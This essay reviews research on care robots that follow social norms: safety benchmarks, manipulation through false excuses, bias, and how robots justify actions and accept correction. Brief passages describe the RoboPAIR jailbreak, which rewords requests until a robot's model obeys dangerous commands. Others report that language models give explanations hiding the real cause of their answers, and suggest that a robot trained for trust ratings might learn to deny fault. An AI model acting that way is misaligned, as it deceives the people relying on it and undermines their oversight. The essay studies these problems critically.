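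Models found it easier to recognise a danger than to judge what to do about it, even in written cases. They also recognised risks less well in videos than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the view that good scores on written cases do not show that a model would act competently in a room with people.

Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots to respect the robot's physical limits. They used just 200 further examples, in which the model listed the objects in the picture and checked each against the limit before answering. It then broke the limits less often than any of the major models they had tested. But a limit such as "Do not lift more than 20 kg" has few exceptions, so this success is only weak evidence that the same training would teach a robot when it may interrupt a private conversation.

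More recent models still make many mistakes. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) thought that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgments did not adequately measure whether models understood hazards and made safe decisions. In *EmbodiSafety*, they tested models on 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 longer ones, set in 844 visual scenes. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. The tasks differ from those in ASIMOV-2.0, so these figures do not show whether models have improved since 2025.

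Most of these tests concern injury, but norms also protect other things, such as privacy. A hospital robot could avoid causing any burns or falls and still read a patient's chart aloud in front of visitors. *NormAct*'s private rooms and *LUDIUS*'s reversed house rules come closer to testing norms that aren't about injury, as does *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark for understanding social norms in physical settings.

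### Acting in time

A correct judgment is useless if it comes too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last safe moment were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about a metre in that time. The model was also judging a clip, whereas a robot at a bedside must decide before it knows how the scene will end. Smaller models respond faster, so engineers often prefer them for robots, but in Jindal and colleagues' tests they usually judged safety less well than large ones.

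Google DeepMind, which developed both ASIMOV benchmarks, released a newer model for robots in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume work only when the area is clear. This is more direct evidence about acting than any score on a written test, although it comes from the developer. When tested on finding the moment something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that stopped that late while pouring water into a patient's glass at 50 millilitres a second would pour about 48 millilitres too much.

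*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another of the company's benchmarks, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a robot's movements. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a sensible response to an unfamiliar exception, but the robot has to notice the exception first. The system that refused to cut the banana had a rule that seemed to apply, so it might have had no reason to ask.

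Stopping for people is a good safeguard, but the rule has exceptions. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user while standing still. A robot that froze whenever someone came near could do the same in a hospital doorway, and it would stay there as long as the person remained close. To serve the rule's purpose, the robot would need to recognize that the person had no other way through and move aside before they reached it.

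Simulations can test such behaviour without putting anyone at risk. However, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, points out that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a robot could recover physically. If a real robot knocks over a patient's drip stand, someone has to attend to the drip. The survey also calls written safety tests useful but limited guides to how robots controlled by language models will behave. Newer benchmarks examine behaviour during the task. *SafeRelBench* (2026) covers safety throughout a process, and *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests how models that turn images and instructions into movement respond to conflicting premises.

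Google DeepMind supplements the model's judgment with physical and operational safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers of protection, including the model's own understanding, to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The company also tells users not to rely on the new model where a malfunction could hurt someone. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses and limits, lists healthcare among the settings where users must not use the model for safety-critical work.

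### False excuses

A robot that accepts exceptions gives people a reason to invent them. Arnold and Scheutz cite a study by the sociologists Sykes and Matza, who described five ways people excuse their delinquency. Someone may argue, for instance, that nobody will get hurt or that a higher loyalty requires the act. A visitor who wants to steal a patient's phone might tell the robot that the patient's daughter needs it urgently. The robot will help thieves if it accepts every such appeal, but it can't reject them all without failing people in real emergencies.

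Robots run by language models can be manipulated into dangerous actions. In an earlier experiment, RoboPAIR, a program kept rewording its requests until the model controlling a robot complied with a dangerous one, and it succeeded every time. Sermanet and colleagues took seven of the resulting commands to a self-driving vehicle, such as driving into a pedestrian, and had a separate model check each one against images of the scene. With no constitution or special instructions, the checker got five of the seven right, compared with four for random guessing. It got all seven right when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and stated that the scene was real. It also got all seven right with one of the generated constitutions and neither of those additions.

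Seven cases are too few to show that the check is reliable, but the method makes sense because the second model can check the story against the road. The method cannot help when the robot has only the story. If someone asks a robot to deliver a cake and the box contains a bomb, the robot cannot discover the bomb by consulting a constitution. Many exceptions on a ward depend on similarly hidden facts, such as whether a patient has agreed to something in private. However well the robot understands the norm, it still needs a trustworthy way to check these facts.

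### Whose judgment counts as correct

These benchmarks measure agreement with people, so their results depend on which people and which questions the researchers choose. Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question and discarded scenes on which they disagreed too much. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy but removes many of the cases in which the purpose of a norm is unclear. A model could score 100% on the remaining scenes and still be useless when a nurse and a patient's family disagree about whether to wake the patient.

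Sermanet and colleagues settled disagreements by voting, and they accept that the voters should represent the people a robot will serve. They did not collect labels from many places and cultures because they considered that too large a task for their study. If few voters use wheelchairs, the majority may see nothing wrong with a robot that parks on a kerb cut.

Pretrained models can also learn prejudice from the same text and images that teach them norms. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues made this charge in their 2022 paper, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*. A test for injuries might not detect this prejudice. A delivery robot that always serves patients with foreign names last might never injure anyone, and each delivery would look acceptable by itself.

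Rules generated from pictures may have the same gap. Sermanet and colleagues print 18 rules from one such constitution, which cover safety, privacy, property and consent, but none mentions treating people equally. A constitution they generated from science fiction does warn against assumptions based on "personal biases". The difference may be accidental, but a photograph can show a chainsaw on a table much more easily than it can show that one patient waits longer than another. To find such bias, researchers would have to give a robot the same request many times, changing only the patient's name, religion or disability, and compare what it does.

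## Giving reasons and taking correction

If a delivery robot makes patients with foreign names wait longer, staff can find the pattern by comparing its deliveries, but the comparison won't show the reason for it. Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Two robots might both stop at every closed curtain, one because it has a rule about privacy and the other because it classifies the fabric as a wall. Staff would see no difference until someone left a curtain half open and the second robot drove through the gap.

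A robot can act rightly without being able to say why, but the people around it need its reasons to predict what it will do next, object to it, or correct it.

### Causes and justifications

Suppose a visitor asks the care robot for a patient's chart, and it refuses. A causal account describes what produced the refusal. In this case, the camera found no staff badge, so the planner gave fetching the chart a low value. A justification explains why the refusal was right, here because the chart is private and the patient has not agreed to share it. An engineer repairing the robot needs the causal account, but a visitor who thinks he is entitled to the chart needs the justification, because it contains the claims he would have to dispute.

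An action can have a good justification that played no part in causing it. If the robot refused to give a visitor a patient's chart only because its battery was low, privacy would still justify the refusal, but once recharged, the robot would give the chart to the next visitor who asked. Conversely, an engineer could give a complete and accurate account of how a bias in the training data caused a patient's long wait without justifying the wait.

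Arnold and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of a robot standing in line. The robot could describe how it learned what standing in line is, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how a line works. Only the last answer gives the norm, and someone who thinks the robot has cut in line will want that answer.

### How a robot with explicit norms answers "why?"

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) built a program that justifies a robot's plan by comparing it with an alternative, which they describe in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. They tested it in a new version of ShopWorld. The robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. Its first rule is never to leave with anything unpaid for, and its second is to leave with as many items as possible. The first rule has priority, so no number of extra items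 would make up for a theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

When someone asks why something happened, the program works as follows:

1. It checks that the thing did happen. If not, it corrects the question.
2. It looks for any course of action that would have prevented it. If there is none, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. Otherwise it plans again, with a temporary rule above all the others that the thing must not happen. The result is the best available alternative.
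4. It compares the rules that each plan breaks.

| Question | What the program finds | The robot's answer, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | It did buy something | It bought the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | No plan achieves this | That was impossible |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | Buying the watch would have been just as good | It could have avoided this without breaking a more important rule |
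| Why didn't you leave with everything? | The best alternative involves theft | That would have broken more important rules |

The owner can then ask how the robot would have left with both items. It answers that it would have picked them up, paid for the watch and walked out. If she asks why that would have been worse, it replies that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch. The answer about buying the glasses is also useful because it shows that the robot had no rule-based reason to prefer them, where a person asked the same question might have made one up.

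The program also finds the smallest set of facts that proves a plan broke a rule. In a simpler shop with one object, three facts prove a theft: the robot had left the shop, it was holding the object, and it had not bought it. The robot doesn't yet include these facts in its spoken answers, but doing so would help people find its mistakes. If the visitor were a newly hired physiotherapist and the care robot told him that he was not on the patient's care team, he would know which fact it had wrong.

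The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its environment works and that every action has its intended result, so it cannot deal with a glass that slips from the robot's grip. It also assumes that the robot followed its rules as well as possible. It therefore never considers whether the alternative would have been better, and a robot could not use it to admit a mistake such as a wrong turn. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of rules.

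In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues had 89 online participants read five short conversations with the shopping robot. Some read the answers above, in ordinary English. Others read vague answers that mentioned more important rules without naming them, or literal translations from the logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". Those who read the ordinary answers rated them easier to understand than the other two groups rated theirs, and felt that they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot to obey norms more than readers of the literal translations did (p = 0.004), but the difference in trust between them and readers of the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

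The study by Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz is good evidence for putting rules into plain English, but weak evidence for the underlying method. They themselves warn against reading it as support for their algorithm, since the versions it compared differed mainly in wording. Participants also only reported that they understood the robot, and nobody checked whether they could predict what it would do in another shop.

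### What a learned reward can explain

Scheutz and Little claim that robots without explicit norms cannot give genuine explanations. Such a robot represents only choices between actions, so it cannot report that two norms conflicted or that it broke one to keep the other.

A robot whose reward function is made of named features can give some reasons for what it does. Suppose a nurse asks a care robot why it didn't take the quick route. The robot could plan again with the quick route required and compare the total rewards of the two routes. If the quick route would have gained 1 point for time and lost 3 for noise, the robot can answer that the noise mattered more. But it can't tell her whether the ward requires quiet or people merely like it, so it can't tell her whether she may order it to hurry. A designer who had turned written norms into penalties could supply that information if she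 had kept the written norms.

Other learned systems reveal less. A neural network might score one route at 4.1 and another at 3.7 without dividing either score into parts that a nurse would recognise. A robot that only imitates predicts its next movement without producing such scores. Engineers can study these systems by changing the input and watching the output, but the patient cannot.

### How reasons affect blame and trust

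People blame robots much as they blame one another, though not always for the same things. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgments of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than a human if it did not.

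A robot that has to choose between norms will therefore upset somebody, but a good justification seems to help. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in all. Robots that named the norms and values behind an action met less disapproval and recovered more trust than robots that only explained why they had acted, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for one action and still believe it is generally able to make trustworthy decisions. For instance, a daughter may be angry that a robot let her father sleep through her visit, but trust it more once she hears that it was protecting his rest.

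Trust may take time to recover. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the players could not see. Half of them got the message "I'm busy." The others read that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

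| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason did little to soften the first reaction, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered. Scores on a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, fell by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the comparison is little evidence of the reason's effect. The two messages also differed in politeness and detail. "I'm busy" is curt, and a friendlier message without a reason might have had some of the same effect.

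When a robot has several reasons to refuse, people mostly want to hear the moral one. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), showed 97 Americans videos of a small robot called Nao. A man or woman told it to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping colleague, and the cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Pushing was fairly hard for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each participant saw three such requests and chose among four refusals each time:

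| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason, whatever the cup contained and however difficult the movement was. Participants disagreed about adding the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral one, while others wanted to know what the robot could do or hoped that the practical reason would discourage further requests. The experimenters had already told participants what the robot could do, and most participants thought the requested action was wrong even when the cup was empty, so people might choose differently when they don't know a robot's limits or when the norm is less obvious.

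Giving only a practical reason for a refusal also encourages people to remove the obstacle. If the care robot says only that it can't reach the patient's chart, a helpful visitor may take the chart down and hand it over.

When a robot has done harm, compensation may be a better remedy than words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and practical failures, and found that compensation worked best. If a robot spills water on a patient's blanket, the patient probably wants a dry blanket more than an explanation.

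### Correcting with words and with examples

A robot that can give reasons for its actions should also be able to respond to the reasons people give it. Arnold and colleagues want people to be able to correct a robot not only afterwards but also while it is acting, before one mistake leads to another.

Suppose the care robot is fetching linen from a storeroom and a porter says, "Not this aisle, it is unsafe." If the robot can turn this into a rule, it can avoid the aisle at once. Suppose instead that it learns from pushes, like the robot arm that Bajcsy and colleagues tested, and that the time saved by using this aisle is worth 1 point. With α = 0.1, each push towards another aisle lowers the weight on this one by 0.1. The two routes score the same after ten pushes, so the porter has to push the robot eleven times. A designer could raise α to 1.5 so that one push is enough, but then somebody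 who bumped into the robot by accident could also make it avoid the aisle.

The porter's words also apply to more situations, because they include a reason. If the robot learns that a shelf is loose, it can keep a patient's wheelchair out of the aisle as well, watch for loose shelves elsewhere, and use the aisle again after the repair. The robot could do none of this with only a learned weight on "this aisle", and somebody would have to push it back towards the aisle once the shelf was safe. If the designer supplied only a feature for narrow aisles, the robot would start to avoid every narrow aisle.

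A single example can also change too much of what a robot has learned. In Scheutz and Little's method, one demonstration of a different action turns an obligation into a permission, because the method assumes that everyone the robot observes follows the same norms. If nine nurses stop to wash their hands at a door and the tenth walks straight in, the robot concludes that washing is optional, and more good examples will not change this. If the robot could accept spoken explanations, a nurse could correct the error by saying "She forgot."

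A robot given an instruction may mistake which aisle the porter means, or stay out for months because he never said when the danger would end. A false instruction also takes effect as fast as a true one, so a robot that believes what people tell it can go wrong after a single lie. A robot that needs eleven pushes to learn is hard to corrupt, though it is annoying to teach.

Giving reasons makes a robot easier to deceive, because naming a norm shows a dishonest person what to lie about. If the robot says that only the care team may read a patient's chart, a curious visitor can claim to be the new physiotherapist. Tan and colleagues' robot gave in to a similar claim when a man said an object was his.

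A robot could reduce the danger by treating different kinds of correction differently. It can check a claim about a shelf by looking, and a claim about someone's job by consulting the staff list. Only the patient can give permission to share his secrets, and only the people who run the ward should be able to change a rule for everyone. Accepting a new restriction from a stranger would usually be safer than accepting a new permission, but restrictions can do harm too. A visitor who said that the man in the second bed was infectious could stop the robot from bringing him water.

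### Fluent reasons from language models

Supporters of learned robots can reply that much of this no longer requires explicit rules. A language model can answer "Why did you do that?" in good English and respond to "not this aisle" without a hand-built parser. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz's system, by contrast, could process English versions of only some of the statements in its logical language. Language models make robots easier to talk to, but a model may write a good justification for an action that had a different cause.

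Researchers test for this by changing something the model should ignore. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, they gave other reasons for the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern. On questions about people, models gave stereotyped answers and again gave other reasons.

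Later models that reason at length before answering did not solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the tests used written questions rather than robot tasks. Still, the results are strong evidence that a sensible explanation does not by itself show what drove a decision.

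In some robots, one model handles conversation while another turns images and instructions into movement. If the robot's arm swerves, the conversation model may have no record of the cause, and can only give what would have been a good reason for swerving.

A hospital can test a robot's stated reason without looking inside its model. If the robot says it refused to show a visitor a chart because the visitor was not on the care team, staff can have someone on the team make the same request. If the robot still refuses, its stated reason was at best incomplete. Staff should also vary things the robot did not mention, such as the visitor's accent, to see whether they affect its decision.

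Explicit norms make such failures less likely, because the program that chose the plan also supplies the justification. But this covers only the planning, so if the camera mistakes an unpaid watch for a paid one, the robot will wrongly report that it broke no rule. Designers can combine the two approaches by having a planner supply the content of the answer and a language model phrase it, but they would then have to check that the model didn't add anything to that content.

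Spoken corrections need a similar check. When a porter tells a robot to avoid an aisle, it may reply "I understand", but the instruction may be lost when the conversation ends unless the system stores it. The reply is therefore poor evidence that the robot has learned anything, and the porter would learn more by watching where it goes the next morning.

### Misplaced trust and responsibility

The experiments on trust are less reassuring if a robot's reasons may be false. In Webb and colleagues' study, players could not see whether anyone needed help to leave the building. The robot told them the truth, but it would have sent the same message if it had invented the evacuation, and they would have had no reason to trust it less.

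Other studies suggest that people respond to how plausible a reason sounds. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied the suspicion people feel when a robot makes an oddly generous offer, such as a cookie with two dollars. A plausible explanation made them less likely to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. This is helpful when the offer is honest, but it is dangerous when the offer is dishonest, because people may overlook real risks.

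*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust changed after a delivery robot failed. When the robot gave a long explanation, people who trusted it kept their trust with a probability of 0.74, and people who had lost trust regained it with a probability of 0.1. Denial was better at preserving high trust, because it shifted the blame elsewhere. The researchers say that a robot at fault should not use denial to hide the truth. But a company that trained its robot to maximise trust ratings might unintentionally teach it to do so.

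Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches how reliable the robot is. If a robot delivers the wrong medicine one time in twenty, a nurse is right to start checking its deliveries after a mistake. A justification that persuaded her to stop would make the ward less safe, even if it raised her rating of the robot.

A well-spoken robot can also draw attention away from the people who built it. When the shopping robot says that leaving with everything would break "more important rules", it does not mention that its designers wrote and ranked those rules. On a ward, "I let him sleep because rest matters more than visits" sounds like the robot's own judgment, even if a manager or a company decided that ranking. The daughter may argue with the robot or blame it, but it can't compensate her and may not be able to change the rule.

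In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot dealing with one person serves the interests of that person, the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or the wider community. They imagine a home robot that plays its manufacturer's jingle whenever someone touches it and looks happy. If asked why, the robot might truthfully answer that people seem to enjoy the tune, but this would leave out the company's interest in having a child associate its brand with comfort.

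This strengthens the case against machines that make moral decisions, but a robot could still explain itself by saying who set a rule as well as what the rule is: "The ward manager asks me not to wake patients before seven. You can speak to her at the desk." Its makers would also need to keep a record of the rules, the sensor readings and the software in use at the time, so that somebody could check the robot's account against what happened. The daughter could then complain to a person who was able to find out whether the robot had followed the rule.
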